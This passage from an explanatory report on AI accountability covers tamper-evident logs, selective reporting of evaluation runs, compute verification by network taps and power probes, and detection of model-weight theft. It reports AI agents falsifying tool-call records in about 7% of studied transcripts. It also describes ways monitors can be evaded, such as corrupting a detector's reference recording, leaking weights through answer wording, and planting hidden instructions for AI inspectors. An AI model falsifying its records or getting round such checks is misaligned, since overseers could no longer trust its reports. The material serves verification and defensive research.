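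A system already on the market by its compliance date is exempt until its design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. Sharif's August draft still gives the old date and wrongly places the six-month rule in Article 12, so it isn't a reliable guide to the law.

The July amendment also gives new powers to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises some AI systems directly. The office can order a company to keep documents and data for an investigation. During an inspection, its officials can seal the company's premises, books and records, presumably with a physical seal.

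Technical standards might eventually require tamper evidence. According to Zhao, in September 2026 an international standard on AI logging had reached its final draft and a European one was awaiting approval. Private parties may demand it sooner. Kuan told Help Net Security that AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, already requires tamper-evident logs, and that insurers are starting to ask about them. Kuan has an interest in saying so because he plans to sell the witness service.

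### Deleting personal data without breaking the seal

Under Article 17 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, people can often demand that a company erase their personal data. A medical assistant's log is full of such data, and deleting an entry breaks the chain. The AI Act doesn't resolve this conflict in favor of keeping the log, because its six-month minimum retention period is subject to data protection law.

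The easiest solution is to keep personal data out of the chain. The entry contains only a hash of the patient's details, and the company stores the details elsewhere. If the patient asks for erasure, the company deletes the details and leaves the hash, so the chain remains valid. The Agent Flight Recorder separates its data this way and puts only the roots of its trees on the blockchain.

However, details such as a birth date are easy to guess, so the company has to add a long random string before hashing, as with a commitment, and delete the string along with the details. Sharif's format doesn't require the random string. It keeps a fingerprint of the erased content, which the draft says nobody can use to recover that content. This is true of long, unpredictable text, but someone could recover a short form with a few possible answers by guessing.

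The company can also encrypt the details of each entry with a separate key and destroy that key when it has to erase the data. Because each entry has its own key, the company can give an auditor the keys to three entries out of a thousand during an investigation and keep the rest private.

The Agent Flight Recorder derives each entry's key from a batch key, so anyone with the batch key can recreate an entry's key after it is destroyed. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore say that the company must also destroy or replace the batch key. By the same logic, it would have to deal with the master secret from which it derives the batch keys. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't promise that destroying keys satisfies the GDPR. That may depend on the country and on what the remaining data reveal.

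Some blockchains that allow deletions use a chameleon hash, which *NovaFabric* mentions as an influence. Whoever holds its secret key can change the data without changing the hash. The key holder could erase a patient's name, but if the developer held the key, they could also rewrite entry 2 of the medical log undetected. The method would be safe only if somebody else held the key.

If personal data are already in the chain, the company can replace the entry with a **tombstone**, a note that an entry existed and why the company deleted it. In Sharif's format, the tombstone keeps the original entry's hash, so investigators can still check that hash against the next entry. They can see that something is missing, but they have to trust the company about the reason. The company could even change the stated reason later, because the chain covers the original entry, not the note. Also recording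 each deletion in a new entry at the end of the log would be safer, because later hashes and anchors would protect that record.

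## What an unbroken seal does not prove about a record

Suppose the developer of the medical assistant shows the hospital this evaluation record: "The model with root 9c4e answered 500 questions about doses on March 3 and gave 4 dangerous answers. The limit was 5, so it passed." The hospital has had the record's hash since March 3, and the hash still matches, so nobody has changed the record since then. The match doesn't show whether the record was true when somebody wrote it, whether anything is missing, or whether the developer picked it over records with worse results. The hash would match in all of these cases, because it was computed from the record as written.

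| Property | How it can fail while the hash still matches |
|---|---|
| Unaltered since sealing | The developer changes 40 dangerous answers to 4 a week later and computes a new hash, and nobody outside has the old one |
| True when written | The developer counts 40 dangerous answers and writes down 4 |
| Complete | The assistant crashed on 30 more questions, and the developer left them out |
| Fairly chosen | The developer ran the test 20 times and sealed the only run that passed |

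An anchor outside the company would expose the later alteration, but the other failures happen before there is a hash to anchor.

### Who writes the record

A record can be false from the start if the person or system it describes can write it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines a July 2026 incident involving OpenAI's agents. It reports falsified tool-call entries, which record an agent's use of other programs, in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts (roughly 7%). Hashing such a transcript would preserve the false entries along with the true ones.

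The recorder therefore has to be out of reach of whoever it records, which in the hospital's case includes both the company and its AI agents. The hospital's own software can easily save each question and answer as it passes through, but events inside the developer's data center are harder to record from outside.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a way to check an operator's claim about what work a GPU is doing. Kimpson clamped a probe around a cable that supplies the GPU with electricity. The operator controls all the software on the GPU but can't touch the probe. A detector, fitted only to recordings of the declared work (answering requests and sitting idle), raises an alarm when the current looks different from those recordings.

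The detector caught all 188 complete bursts of training that Kimpson hid among ordinary requests, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. But these results come from a single GPU running a small model with 168 million parameters, and Kimpson didn't test an operator who adapts to evade the detector.

The detector also depends on a reference recording of normal current, which the operator might corrupt. Kimpson set the alarm threshold so that 5% of the recording's 340 five-second windows would exceed it. Adding 18 windows (90 seconds) of training brought the share of training to just over 5%, which raised the threshold to the level of training. The detector then missed one form of hidden training completely and raised no false alarms, so the verifier would have had no reason to suspect anything. Testing the detector on undisguised training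 wouldn't have revealed the problem, because it still caught more than 99% of that. The verifier needs to supervise the reference recording as closely as the later monitoring.

### Entries that nobody made

A hash chain can reveal that somebody deleted an entry, but it can't reveal an event that nobody logged.

Sequence numbers reveal a missing entry only if each number is assigned before anyone decides whether to make the entry. If the logging program assigns a number only when an entry is made, an engineer can skip an entry without leaving a gap, because the next entry takes the number. Companies that print numbers on their blank receipts avoid this problem, since a missing receipt leaves a gap. The hospital can do the same by numbering its questions. If it has sent 4,120 questions and the developer's log has no answer to number 2,312, an entry is missing. However, nobody outside the developer's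 company can number an engineer's decision to turn off the dose check, so the log could omit that decision without leaving a gap.

A gap in regular "all well" messages can reveal that a recorder has stopped, but the messages would keep arriving on time even if somebody had set the logging program to ignore certain events.

Accounting for computing time can expose work that left no entry at all. The idea, as *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) explains, is to verify every job that a data center ran and show that the jobs add up to its total capacity, including any time when chips were idle or offline. If they do, there was no room for anything else. A company could use this to prove that it hasn't trained a model above a certain size. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives a formula for the amount of computing that a cloud company provides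 to a customer:

computing = peak operations per second × utilization × active seconds × number of chips

For example, 1,000 chips that each peak at 10¹⁵ operations per second perform about 10²⁴ operations in 30 days if they run at 40% of that peak. If the logged jobs account for only 7 × 10²³, nearly a third of the work is unexplained. The inputs to the formula come from the cloud company's allocation logs, bills and usage data, so they need an outside check too.

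A gap between the computation a company reports and what its chips performed may also have an innocent explanation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. A company might therefore report a training run of 10²⁵ operations when its chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵, leaving a third of their work unexplained.

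This kind of accounting is much better at finding a large hidden job than a small one. In 30 days, 1,000 chips provide 720,000 chip-hours. If the accounts are accurate to within 1%, as many as 7,200 chip-hours could be missing. If one run of the dose test uses eight chips for an hour, the developer could fit in 900 unrecorded runs.

### One pass in 20 runs

Unrecorded runs matter because a bad model sometimes passes by luck. The test may draw its questions at random from a larger set, and the model picks its words partly at random. Suppose a bad model has a 5% chance of passing each run, and the runs are independent. The chance of at least one pass in n runs is

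1 − 0.95ⁿ

| Runs | Chance of at least one pass |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 60 | 95% |

If a model has a 5% chance of passing a test on each independent run, the chance that it passes at least once in 20 runs is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The developer can then seal a passing run and delete the others. The sealed record is an unaltered, true and complete account of that run, but it is misleading because it omits the other runs.

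Running a test again is often cheap. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) treats this as a reason to register plans, because high costs no longer discourage researchers from trying one setting after another until something works. It disagrees with an earlier argument that there is little point in registering plans "when it costs $1 and 30 seconds to run an experiment". At that rate, 20 runs cost $20 and take ten minutes.

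A developer can also be selective without repeating a test, by publishing only the tests on which the model does well, comparing it only with weaker systems, or choosing the most flattering method of analysis. Carro, Burnell and colleagues list these methods in *PREP-Eval*, a proposed procedure for AI evaluations. They also looked at recent reports by leading developers on their own models and found very little about whether the models had taken other tests that went unreported. Outside testing doesn't necessarily solve this, because, as Brundage and colleagues note, developers can strongly influence when such tests happen, what they cover and what gets published.

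Outsiders can rarely check for selection in published results. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). Only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organizations had measured the same thing, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold. Different settings could explain some of the disagreement, but 96.5% of the results lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature.

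The database also has a field for a link to a plan registered in advance, but it was empty for all 635 benchmarks. That probably understates somewhat how often plans are registered, since the database covers only public records and plans can be private. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, has said that it registers plans before testing.

### Committing before the test

Medicine had a similar problem with drug companies that buried unfavorable trials. Most countries now require researchers to register a trial's methods and planned analysis before it begins. For the dose test, an equivalent procedure would look like this:

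1. The developer writes a plan that gives the model's Merkle root, a hash of the task set, the settings, the number of runs and the pass mark. It sends the verifier a commitment to the plan.
2. Only then does the verifier send a random seed for each run. The seeds determine which questions the run draws and how the model makes its random word choices.
3. The developer performs each run once and sends the verifier a hash of the result as soon as the run ends.
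4. The developer publishes the plan and every run, including failures and crashes, and explains any departure from the plan.
5. The verifier checks the plan against the commitment, the seeds against its own list, and the number of published runs against the number promised.

If the plan specifies 20 runs, a developer who gets one lucky pass must also publish the 19 failures. A model with a 5% chance of passing each run would average one pass in 20, so this result would not be impressive. The plan could instead require at least four passes, which such a model would get only 1.6% of the time.

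Omitting any of these details leaves the developer a loophole. Without the number of runs, it can stop as soon as the model passes. Without the model's root, it can test 20 versions and report the best, or release a different version from the one it tested, as Meta did with Llama 4. If it chooses its own seeds, it can try thousands in private and then write its plan around the ones that worked.

Carro and colleagues call registering a finished study "post-registration". Their main defense against it is to have reviewers comment on the plan, since even a small required change can make the old results useless. Having the verifier supply the seeds has the same effect and takes less work.

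A developer might worry in turn that the verifier will pick unlucky seeds. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) uses a "coin flip" to settle a similar dispute over random numbers in network traffic. Each side picks a number and sends the other a commitment to it. Both then reveal their numbers and combine them. Neither can adjust its number after seeing the other's, so the result is random as long as at least one side chose randomly.

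Another way to rule out post-registration is to register the plan before the model exists. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) committed to its datasets, 11 configurations and rules for excluding data on March 25, 2026, then ran the tests on six models that came out later. A developer could register its tests before it finishes training and add the model's root afterward, but it might then train the model to pass them. To prevent this, an independent body could keep the questions secret, as *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends.

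Developers should also commit in advance to how they will interpret the results. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological dangers, developers should state which results would have changed their conclusion. They get full credit only if they also report whether they registered this in advance, publicly or with a credible third party.

A developer could still make 20 separate commitments and open only the one that worked out, so the verifier should keep a list of all of them and ask about any that the developer never opens. *PRML*, a proposed file format for such commitments, is meant to make them easy to check, but its creator estimates that adoption is close to zero.

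Committing to a test in advance doesn't make an easy test harder, so someone independent still has to judge whether 500 questions about doses are the right ones. It also doesn't stop the developer from recording a result of 4 when the actual result is 40. To guard against that, the verifier has to re-run the test, have it run on protected hardware, or capture the evidence itself.

### Recording a data center from outside

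The fullest design for independent capture so far comes from Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Cankaya has in mind rival countries, such as the United States and China, that have agreed to limits on AI. The prover runs a data center, and the verifier is the other country. Neither trusts the other's chips. The system would work like this:

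1. Devices called **network taps** sit on the cables between a group of AI servers and the outside world. They copy the traffic in both directions and hash it in batches.
2. The hashes leave through an optical fiber that splits in two, so the prover and the verifier receive the same signal. The verifier gets only these commitments, never the traffic itself.
3. The prover recomputes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic, to make sure the taps aren't sending out secrets. It stores the traffic together with a list of what each part contains.
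4. Weeks or months later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random and asks for the data behind them.
5. The prover feeds the data into isolated computers inside its own building. There are at least three sets, one trusted by each side and one by a third party. Each set checks the data against the hashes, re-runs the model's calculations and examines whether the agreement allowed that use.
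6. If all the computers agree, a minimal result leaves the building.

A prover that can't produce data matching a hash fails the check. If a re-run gives a different output, or the computers' results differ, the two sides investigate.

The design addresses truth by not letting the prover do the recording, and fair choice by letting the verifier pick the sample. It also makes gaps easy to notice, because if a prover disabled a tap, the verifier would see that the hashes had stopped unless the prover forged plausible replacements.

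Random samples can be small. If a fraction p of the activity breaks the rules, and the checks always recognize a violation, the chance that n checks find at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of the activity breaks the rules, a verifier who makes 300 checks has a 95% chance of finding a violation. If 0.1% does, the verifier needs about 3,000 checks for the same chance. These numbers don't depend on the size of the data center.

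Sampling is much worse at finding a single event. If one answer in a million contains a dangerous dose, 300 random checks have about a 0.03% chance of finding it. After an accident, though, investigators know roughly when it happened and can ask for the traffic from that period.

Cankaya doubts that totals, such as the number of operations used for training, would be enough to expose covert AI development, so the taps are designed to record individual requests. But much of the system doesn't exist yet. Cankaya responded to *If you can't trust, then verify*, a plain-language account of the system, by asking for a reminder that it is a proposal and that many parts need extensive work. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration version of one tap would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

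The working paper assumes that somebody has already installed the taps securely, and leaves open how to install or power them. It also assumes constant surveillance of the building. Cankaya treats tamper-evident seals as a useful extra layer, but doesn't expect them to stop a highly capable state unless there are also cameras, sensors or guards.

All communication is supposed to pass through the taps, but a data center could also leak information through radio waves, sound or its power lines. Cankaya thinks it is much more realistic to keep such leaks below kilobits per second than to eliminate them. At one kilobit per second, about 11 MB could escape each day, enough for roughly two million words. That may be tolerable for a treaty aimed at large-scale cheating. But a developer who secretly repeats the dose test needs to leak only one bit, pass or fail. The command to start the test would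 normally go through a tap, but a random sample would probably miss it.

Another difficulty with the re-runs is that the verifier needs to explain everything that leaves the servers, including file transfers and maintenance sessions as well as answers. Cankaya asks engineers how much of this traffic they could make reproducible. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* describes a related system that measures how well permitted calculations predict each output, so it doesn't need a perfect match. Better predictions leave less room to hide the results of undeclared work.

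Even a perfect recording needs interpretation. Checking whether a model is on an approved list is simple, but deciding whether someone used it for a forbidden purpose takes judgment. Cankaya suggests using AI inspectors for this, but acknowledges that instructions hidden in the data might manipulate them.

Finally, the design relies on the prover's fear of getting caught, but a failed check doesn't prove that the prover cheated. A hash may also fail to match because a cosmic ray flipped a bit in memory. If the verifier treats every fault as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse, but a prover that can dismiss every mismatch as a fault has less to fear. Cankaya wants the two sides to agree beforehand on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations that ends in a finding of either error or malice, but leaves them to negotiate the details.

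## Why a seal cannot show that a model was copied

A thief who copies the medical assistant's weights does not change them. If the hospital asks for a hash check the next morning, the root will still match the one in the evaluation record, however many times the weights were copied.

For a shipping container, an unbroken seal is some evidence against theft. The reasoning goes like this:

1. The contents can leave only through the opening.
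2. Using the opening breaks the seal.
3. The seal is unbroken.
4. Therefore the contents are all there, and nobody has touched them.

The Los Alamos tests showed that the second premise is doubtful for real seals. If it holds, the conclusion still depends on an unstated assumption that whatever a thief takes is missing afterwards.

While a model is in service, servers load its weights into memory, backup software copies them, and engineers move them between data centers. None of this breaks the seal, because reading a file doesn't change its hash. A stolen copy is bit-for-bit identical to the original, so it has the same root hash, and the developer's signature is valid for it. The thief can even use the published root hash to check that the download was complete.

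If the root matches, the weights are complete and unaltered, but the match is no evidence about who else has them.

The container argument does work for a file if the only copy is on a drive in a sealed bag, because nobody can read the file without opening the bag. But nobody can use the file while the bag stays sealed. The argument also works for the chips that run a model, because a stolen chip leaves a gap in the rack. Harack, Trager and colleagues note in *Verification for International AI Governance* that computing hardware is physical, so it is easier to put verifiable controls on it than on data or algorithms.

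### Integrity, secrecy and exclusive possession

Banerjee and Aarne classify stealing a model's weights as a breach of confidentiality and planting a backdoor as a breach of integrity. The security consultant Donn Parker argued in 1998 that possession should count as a separate security property. If a thief steals a sealed envelope containing a bank card and its PIN, the PIN stays secret until the thief opens the envelope, but the owner has already lost control of it. When a digital file is stolen, the owner usually still has a copy, so the property at stake is exclusive possession, meaning that nobody else has one.

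| Event | Integrity | Secrecy | Exclusive possession | Root of the developer's files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An employee alters the weights | Lost | Kept | Kept | Changes |
| A thief copies the weights | Kept | Lost | Lost | Stays the same |
| A thief copies an encrypted backup but not the key | Kept | Kept while the key is safe | Lost | Stays the same |
| The developer publishes the weights | Kept | Given up | Given up | Stays the same |

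Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a proposal for regulating AI developers, classifies both the theft of a model's weights and their malicious modification as "critical safety incidents". A developer that relied on hashes alone could detect the modification but not the theft.

A rival can also copy much of what a model does without touching its weights. In **distillation**, the rival trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), US agencies say that six China-based companies used large distillation campaigns to extract capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. Sealing or locking the weight files does not reveal or prevent this copying, because the rival never needs access to them.

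### Where a hash is better than a seal

In other ways, digital seals are better than the comparison with a container suggests. Johnston's team could defeat a typical physical seal in under a minute. Finding an altered file that matches a given SHA-256 hash by trial and error would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts, or more than 10⁴⁸ years on a machine that made a billion trillion attempts per second. Counterfeiting the hash is also pointless, because it is public. Every verifier can keep a perfect copy of the hash, whereas most inspectors of physical seals have no genuine seal to compare against.

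Easy copying can even be an advantage for an audit log. Suppose five independent organizations each hold a copy of the log, and an intruder has a 10% chance of breaking into each one. To edit the log secretly, the intruder has to change all five copies, which has a probability of 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. Libraries use the same principle to preserve electronic journals through LOCKSS ("Lots of Copies Keep Stuff Safe"), a system that began at Stanford.

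However, the intruder needs only one copy to read the log, and the chance of getting at least one is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Each extra copy therefore makes secret editing harder but secret reading easier. The easier reading matters little if the holders keep only hashes, as log witnesses do, but it matters a great deal for secret weights, so the developer should keep as few copies of those as it can.

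### Watching the exits

Since a copied file shows no sign of it, a developer has to look for signs elsewhere.

The closest equivalent to a seal on access to the weights is a record of everyone who reads them. An automatic alarm can respond to an unusual read within seconds, and investigators can consult the record months later if nobody has edited it. On the web page for its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic (2026) still lists security plans from October 2024, which it called non-binding. They include monitoring access to the weights and granting access only temporarily, with a colleague's approval. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic (2026) now aims to have central records of all its critical AI development by January 2027 and to use AI to search them for suspicious behavior.

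Theft can look like normal use in the developer's records. If servers load the model 300 times a day, one more read from one of those servers won't stand out. The records may also not show that someone took a backup disk or read the weights from a running machine's memory. Once a copy is outside the developer's systems, the thief can duplicate it without adding anything to the records.

Misuse of a model can also continue for some time before the company finds out. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors exploited a flaw to get an access key and used Anthropic's models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. The route stayed open for several weeks. Anthropic apparently learned of it from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained the problem within 90 minutes.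 Nobody took any weights, but copying them over a fast connection would take much less than several weeks.

A developer can also limit how much data leaves the building. The time a thief needs is the size of the file divided by the speed of the connection:

| Limit on outgoing data | 140 GB model | Same model rounded to 4 bits (35 GB) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits per second | 3 hours | 47 minutes |
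| 1 megabit per second | 13 days | 3 days |
| 10 kilobits per second | 3.5 years | 11 months |

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) describes upload limits as one of the simplest and most effective defenses. But as its title implies, a thief can compress the model first and accept a somewhat worse copy. Limiting network traffic also doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk.

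### Weights hidden in answers

A model has to send out answers, so no limit on its output can rule out leaks completely. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, consider a hacker who controls a server and hides pieces of the weights in the wording of the model's answers. They distinguish leaks by speed. A fast leak ends before anyone can react. One that takes days or weeks gives the security team a chance to step in, and one that takes years may deliver a model that is no longer worth having.

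Their defense is to re-run answers on a trusted server with the same random seed, as in Token-DiFR, and look for word choices that rounding can't explain. For a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, they estimate that less than 0.5% of the traffic could carry stolen data past the check. If a service sends out 1,000 GB a day, the time needed to steal a 1 TB model rises from about one day to more than 200. (They give the rate of false alarms as 1% in one place and 0.01% in another.)

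Even if only one token in 10,000 caused a false alarm, a busy service would have constant alarms. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tried sounding an alarm at the first token that Rinberg and colleagues' earlier method classed as dangerous. The alarm went off in at least 98% of harmless streams of 250 answers, and it missed the simpler of their two attacks entirely. The comparison is a bit harsh, because Rinberg and colleagues hadn't specified how to combine evidence from many answers.

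The newer method keeps a running score, which starts at 1. After each answer it multiplies the score by

1 + λ(A − q)

A is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 otherwise. The number q is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain one, and λ determines how strongly each answer counts. For example, if q is 0.1 and λ is 2, a suspicious answer multiplies the score by 2.8 and a clean one by 0.8. If half the answers are suspicious, the score passes 200 and triggers the alarm after about 14 answers. With honest traffic, the score doesn't grow on average, and by a theorem from 1939 its chance of ever reaching 200 is at most one in 200. Allowing for errors in estimating q brings the total risk of a false alarm to 1%, however long the monitoring lasts. The real method averages seven such scores, for mismatches of different sizes. The guarantee holds only if future traffic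 resembles the traffic used to estimate q, so a change in users or software may require a new estimate.

The method caught the simpler attack every time on all four models in the study, after a median of 6 to 14 answers. A hacker who knew the random seeds was harder to catch. The method always detected a leak of 0.026 bits per token from Qwen3-32B within 250 answers, but it never detected a leak of 0.030 bits per token from Qwen3-30B-A3B, whose answers vary more even without a leak.

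At 0.030 bits per token, leaking the 140 GB model would take about 37 trillion tokens, or ten years for a service that writes 10 billion tokens a day. But leaking a 256-bit signing key would take only about 8,500 tokens, or roughly 30 answers. With that key, the hacker could sign altered weights in the developer's name. Slowing leaks therefore protects weights much better than it protects the keys used to make the seals.

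### Decoys and marked copies

Decoy files are another way to catch a thief. Anthropic's 2024 plans included decoys such as "fake model weights". Employees have no reason to open a decoy, so an alarm has few innocent causes, and it comes at once. If there are nine convincing decoys and one real file, a thief who picks one at random has a 90% chance of setting off the alarm. A thief who knows which file the servers load has almost no chance of doing so, which makes decoys better at catching outsiders than employees.

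A developer can also make tiny changes to the weights, different for each customer, and record them so that it can trace a leaked copy. If the changes encode a 32-bit number, an unrelated file has about one chance in 4.3 billion of containing a particular customer's number. In January 2024, after a model appeared online, Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, said that an employee of an early customer had leaked a watermarked version of one of the company's models.

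Marks reveal a leak only after it has happened, and only if somebody examines the leaked copy or its answers. A government that runs a stolen model in a closed building may never let outsiders see either. Rounding or further training can blur a mark, and two customers who compare their copies can see where the marks differ. In 1995 Boneh and Shaw showed how to design marks that still identify at least one member of a group that combines its copies, as long as the group isn't too large, but these marks have to be longer.

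Without adding a mark, a developer can compare a suspect model's unusual answers with those of its own model. This kind of fingerprinting may show that the suspect model is a copy, but not which customer leaked it.

### Proving that a copy is gone

When a customer's contract ends, the developer may want proof that the customer has deleted the weights. In 2010 Perito and Tsudik described a **proof of erasure** for small devices. For a device with 64 KB of memory, it works roughly like this:

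1. The verifier sends 64 KB of random data, which fill the memory.
2. Only then does the verifier send a random key.
3. The device hashes the data together with the key and returns the result.
4. The verifier computes the same hash and compares.

Random data doesn't compress, so a device that still stores all of it has no room for anything else. The key comes last because otherwise the device could hash the data as it arrived and then delete it.

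The verifier has to know exactly how much memory the device has, and the device must not get outside help. Both conditions are plausible for a small sensor. But a customer with a data center could pass the test on every server while keeping the 140 GB model on a memory card the size of a fingernail.

In theory, quantum physics offers a stronger kind of proof. In 2020 Broadbent and Islam published a scheme for **certified deletion**, in which the recipient of an encrypted message can prove that they destroyed it unread. They point out that this is impossible with ordinary data, because the recipient could always have kept a copy. An unknown quantum state, however, cannot be copied perfectly.

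The scheme works because a particle can carry a bit in two incompatible ways, and measuring it in the wrong way gives a random result and destroys the bit. The sender puts the information needed to recover the message into some particles in the first way, mixes in test particles prepared in the second way, and doesn't reveal which are which. To delete the message, the recipient measures every particle in the second way and returns the results. The sender then checks the results for the test particles. If the recipient had measured everything in the first way to keep the message, each test result would have a 50% chance of being wrong. With 50 test particles, the chance of passing the check would be about one in 10¹⁵. After a successful deletion, the recipient can't recover the message even with the decryption key.

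Reading the contents now leaves a mark, which is the premise the container argument was missing. But model weights are ordinary bits on ordinary disks. Even if a developer delivered them in quantum form, the customer would have to decrypt them to run the model, and could then copy them like any other file. The proof covers only a recipient who hasn't yet received the key, so it does not apply to a customer who has used the model for a year.

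### Theft and the case for prevention

Stolen weights are probably the clearest case for prevention over detection, because a developer that discovers a theft cannot make the weights secret again, whereas a hospital that discovers altered weights can reload the originals.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo and colleagues at the research organization RAND, provided the framework for most later work. It listed 38 ways to attack a model's weights and defined five levels of security. As Rinberg and colleagues summarize them, a system at Level 1 can probably stop amateurs, and one at Level 3 can stop criminal syndicates or insiders. Level 4 is meant to stop most standard operations by the most capable states and similar institutions, and Level 5 could plausibly stop most of their top-priority operations.

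No developer has announced that it has reached Level 5. In March 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a draft of what it would require, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They worked with security staff from leading AI companies and assumed an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Their design keeps the weights in isolated "enclaves", each inside a single building, with hardware that caps the flow of outgoing data. The cap is meant to prevent theft "even if attempts go undetected".

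The cap works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave. Larger transfers would have to go on encrypted disks, and Thiergart and colleagues concede that this may make it infeasible to train one model across several distant data centers. They also want chips that resist physical attack and perhaps erase their secrets when attacked, because the weights must be unencrypted while a chip computes with them.

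Companies' public commitments fall well short of this. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its "ASL-3" protections, partly to keep weights "from being illicitly obtained", according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). That month it also excluded sophisticated insiders, and insiders working for a state, from the threats the security standard covers.

Anthropic's older policy had also committed it to stronger security for more capable models. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that a new version in February 2026 moved RAND's Level 4 to a list of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic kept its existing protections but argued that it would fall behind if it took on such costs alone. Williams and Freund think the collective problem is real. On balance, they prefer honesty about constraints to promises that a company won't keep, but they worry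 that others will use the change as an excuse. Eleven other companies had adopted similar policies by February 2026.

Anthropic currently aims to greatly harden its systems against theft and sabotage by July 2027. In October 2026 it reported building prototypes of isolated environments to measure how much they would slow its work, though it had not focused on physical security to match. It plans to run models in isolated environments "in the near future", although in May it had doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. In its policy, Anthropic calls such goals "not hard commitments", and it says it can't assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers.

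The same roadmap reports faster progress on integrity. Anthropic now signs all tokens that pass through its internal systems, which has already exposed one rare and harmless fault. It has also built a prototype that checks whether answers in its live service come from a specific set of weights.

### Weights that anyone can download

Some developers publish their weights. A hash or signature then lets users check that they have the authentic version, but it can't stop anybody from making an altered one. A hospital that downloads a model will want to check, because it needs the original. A mismatched hash won't deter somebody who wants a version that answers dangerous questions, because they are looking for an altered model.

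The usual way to alter a model is **fine-tuning**, or training it a little further on new examples. This can remove a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. Developers can't control a downloaded copy, so researchers have tried to design weights with built-in safeguards that survive fine-tuning. Here, "tamper-resistant" means that the safeguards are hard to remove by further training.

TAR, a well-known defense that Tamirisa and colleagues introduced in 2024, simulates attacks during training and adjusts the weights to help the safeguards withstand them. Developers of such defenses often report that they survive thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, each of which adjusts the weights slightly. According to a 2025 review cited in *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the best last only several hundred steps when outsiders test them.

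Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open models, including five with added defenses, against nine kinds of tampering. For each combination they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result that cost the model no more than 10% of its score on a test of general knowledge. They rated harmfulness from 0 to 1, according to how fully and convincingly the model answered harmful requests. Every model reached more than 0.74. These are the results for one Llama model with 8 billion parameters:

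| Version | Worst harmfulness after tampering | Knowledge score before tampering |
|---|---|---|
| No added defense | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| CRL, a newer defense | 0.87 | 0.45 |
| TAR | 0.76 | 0.18 |

TAR made the model somewhat harder to misuse, but also much worse at other tasks. About 8 of the 27 percentage points it lost on the knowledge test came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. When Hossain and colleagues applied TAR themselves to three models, average harmfulness after malicious tampering fell from 0.85 to 0.79 on one and didn't improve on the other two.

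Some defenses did better against a much weaker attack. After careful tuning, one called Booster cut harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model, though it failed against the full-strength attack. Such a defense might still be worth having to guard against accidents, because the study found that fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken safeguards. Most of the tests used models with at most 8 billion parameters, but two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion, were about as easy to alter.

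One explanation is that these defenses leave the dangerous knowledge in the model and only make it harder to reach. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) warns that such safeguards remain vulnerable even to attacks without fine-tuning. It proposes also training against one such attack. This made attacks with and without fine-tuning less successful, but it doesn't remove the knowledge.

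The alternative is to keep the knowledge out from the start. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered documents about dangerous biology out of the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times as much as defenses added after training withstood. They showed no visible loss of unrelated abilities. Hossain and colleagues didn't test this approach, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.

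Filtering seems more promising because an attacker has to supply the missing knowledge instead of uncovering it. But a developer can't apply it to a model that has already been trained, and O'Brien and colleagues found that their models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt. Someone who connects such a model to a search engine may therefore get around the filter without changing the weights.

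## What tamper-resistant storage and hardware add

Tamper-resistant storage and hardware cannot prevent changes to model weights that are already on someone else's computer. They are more useful for logs and signing keys, which can stay in one place.

### Storage that refuses to overwrite

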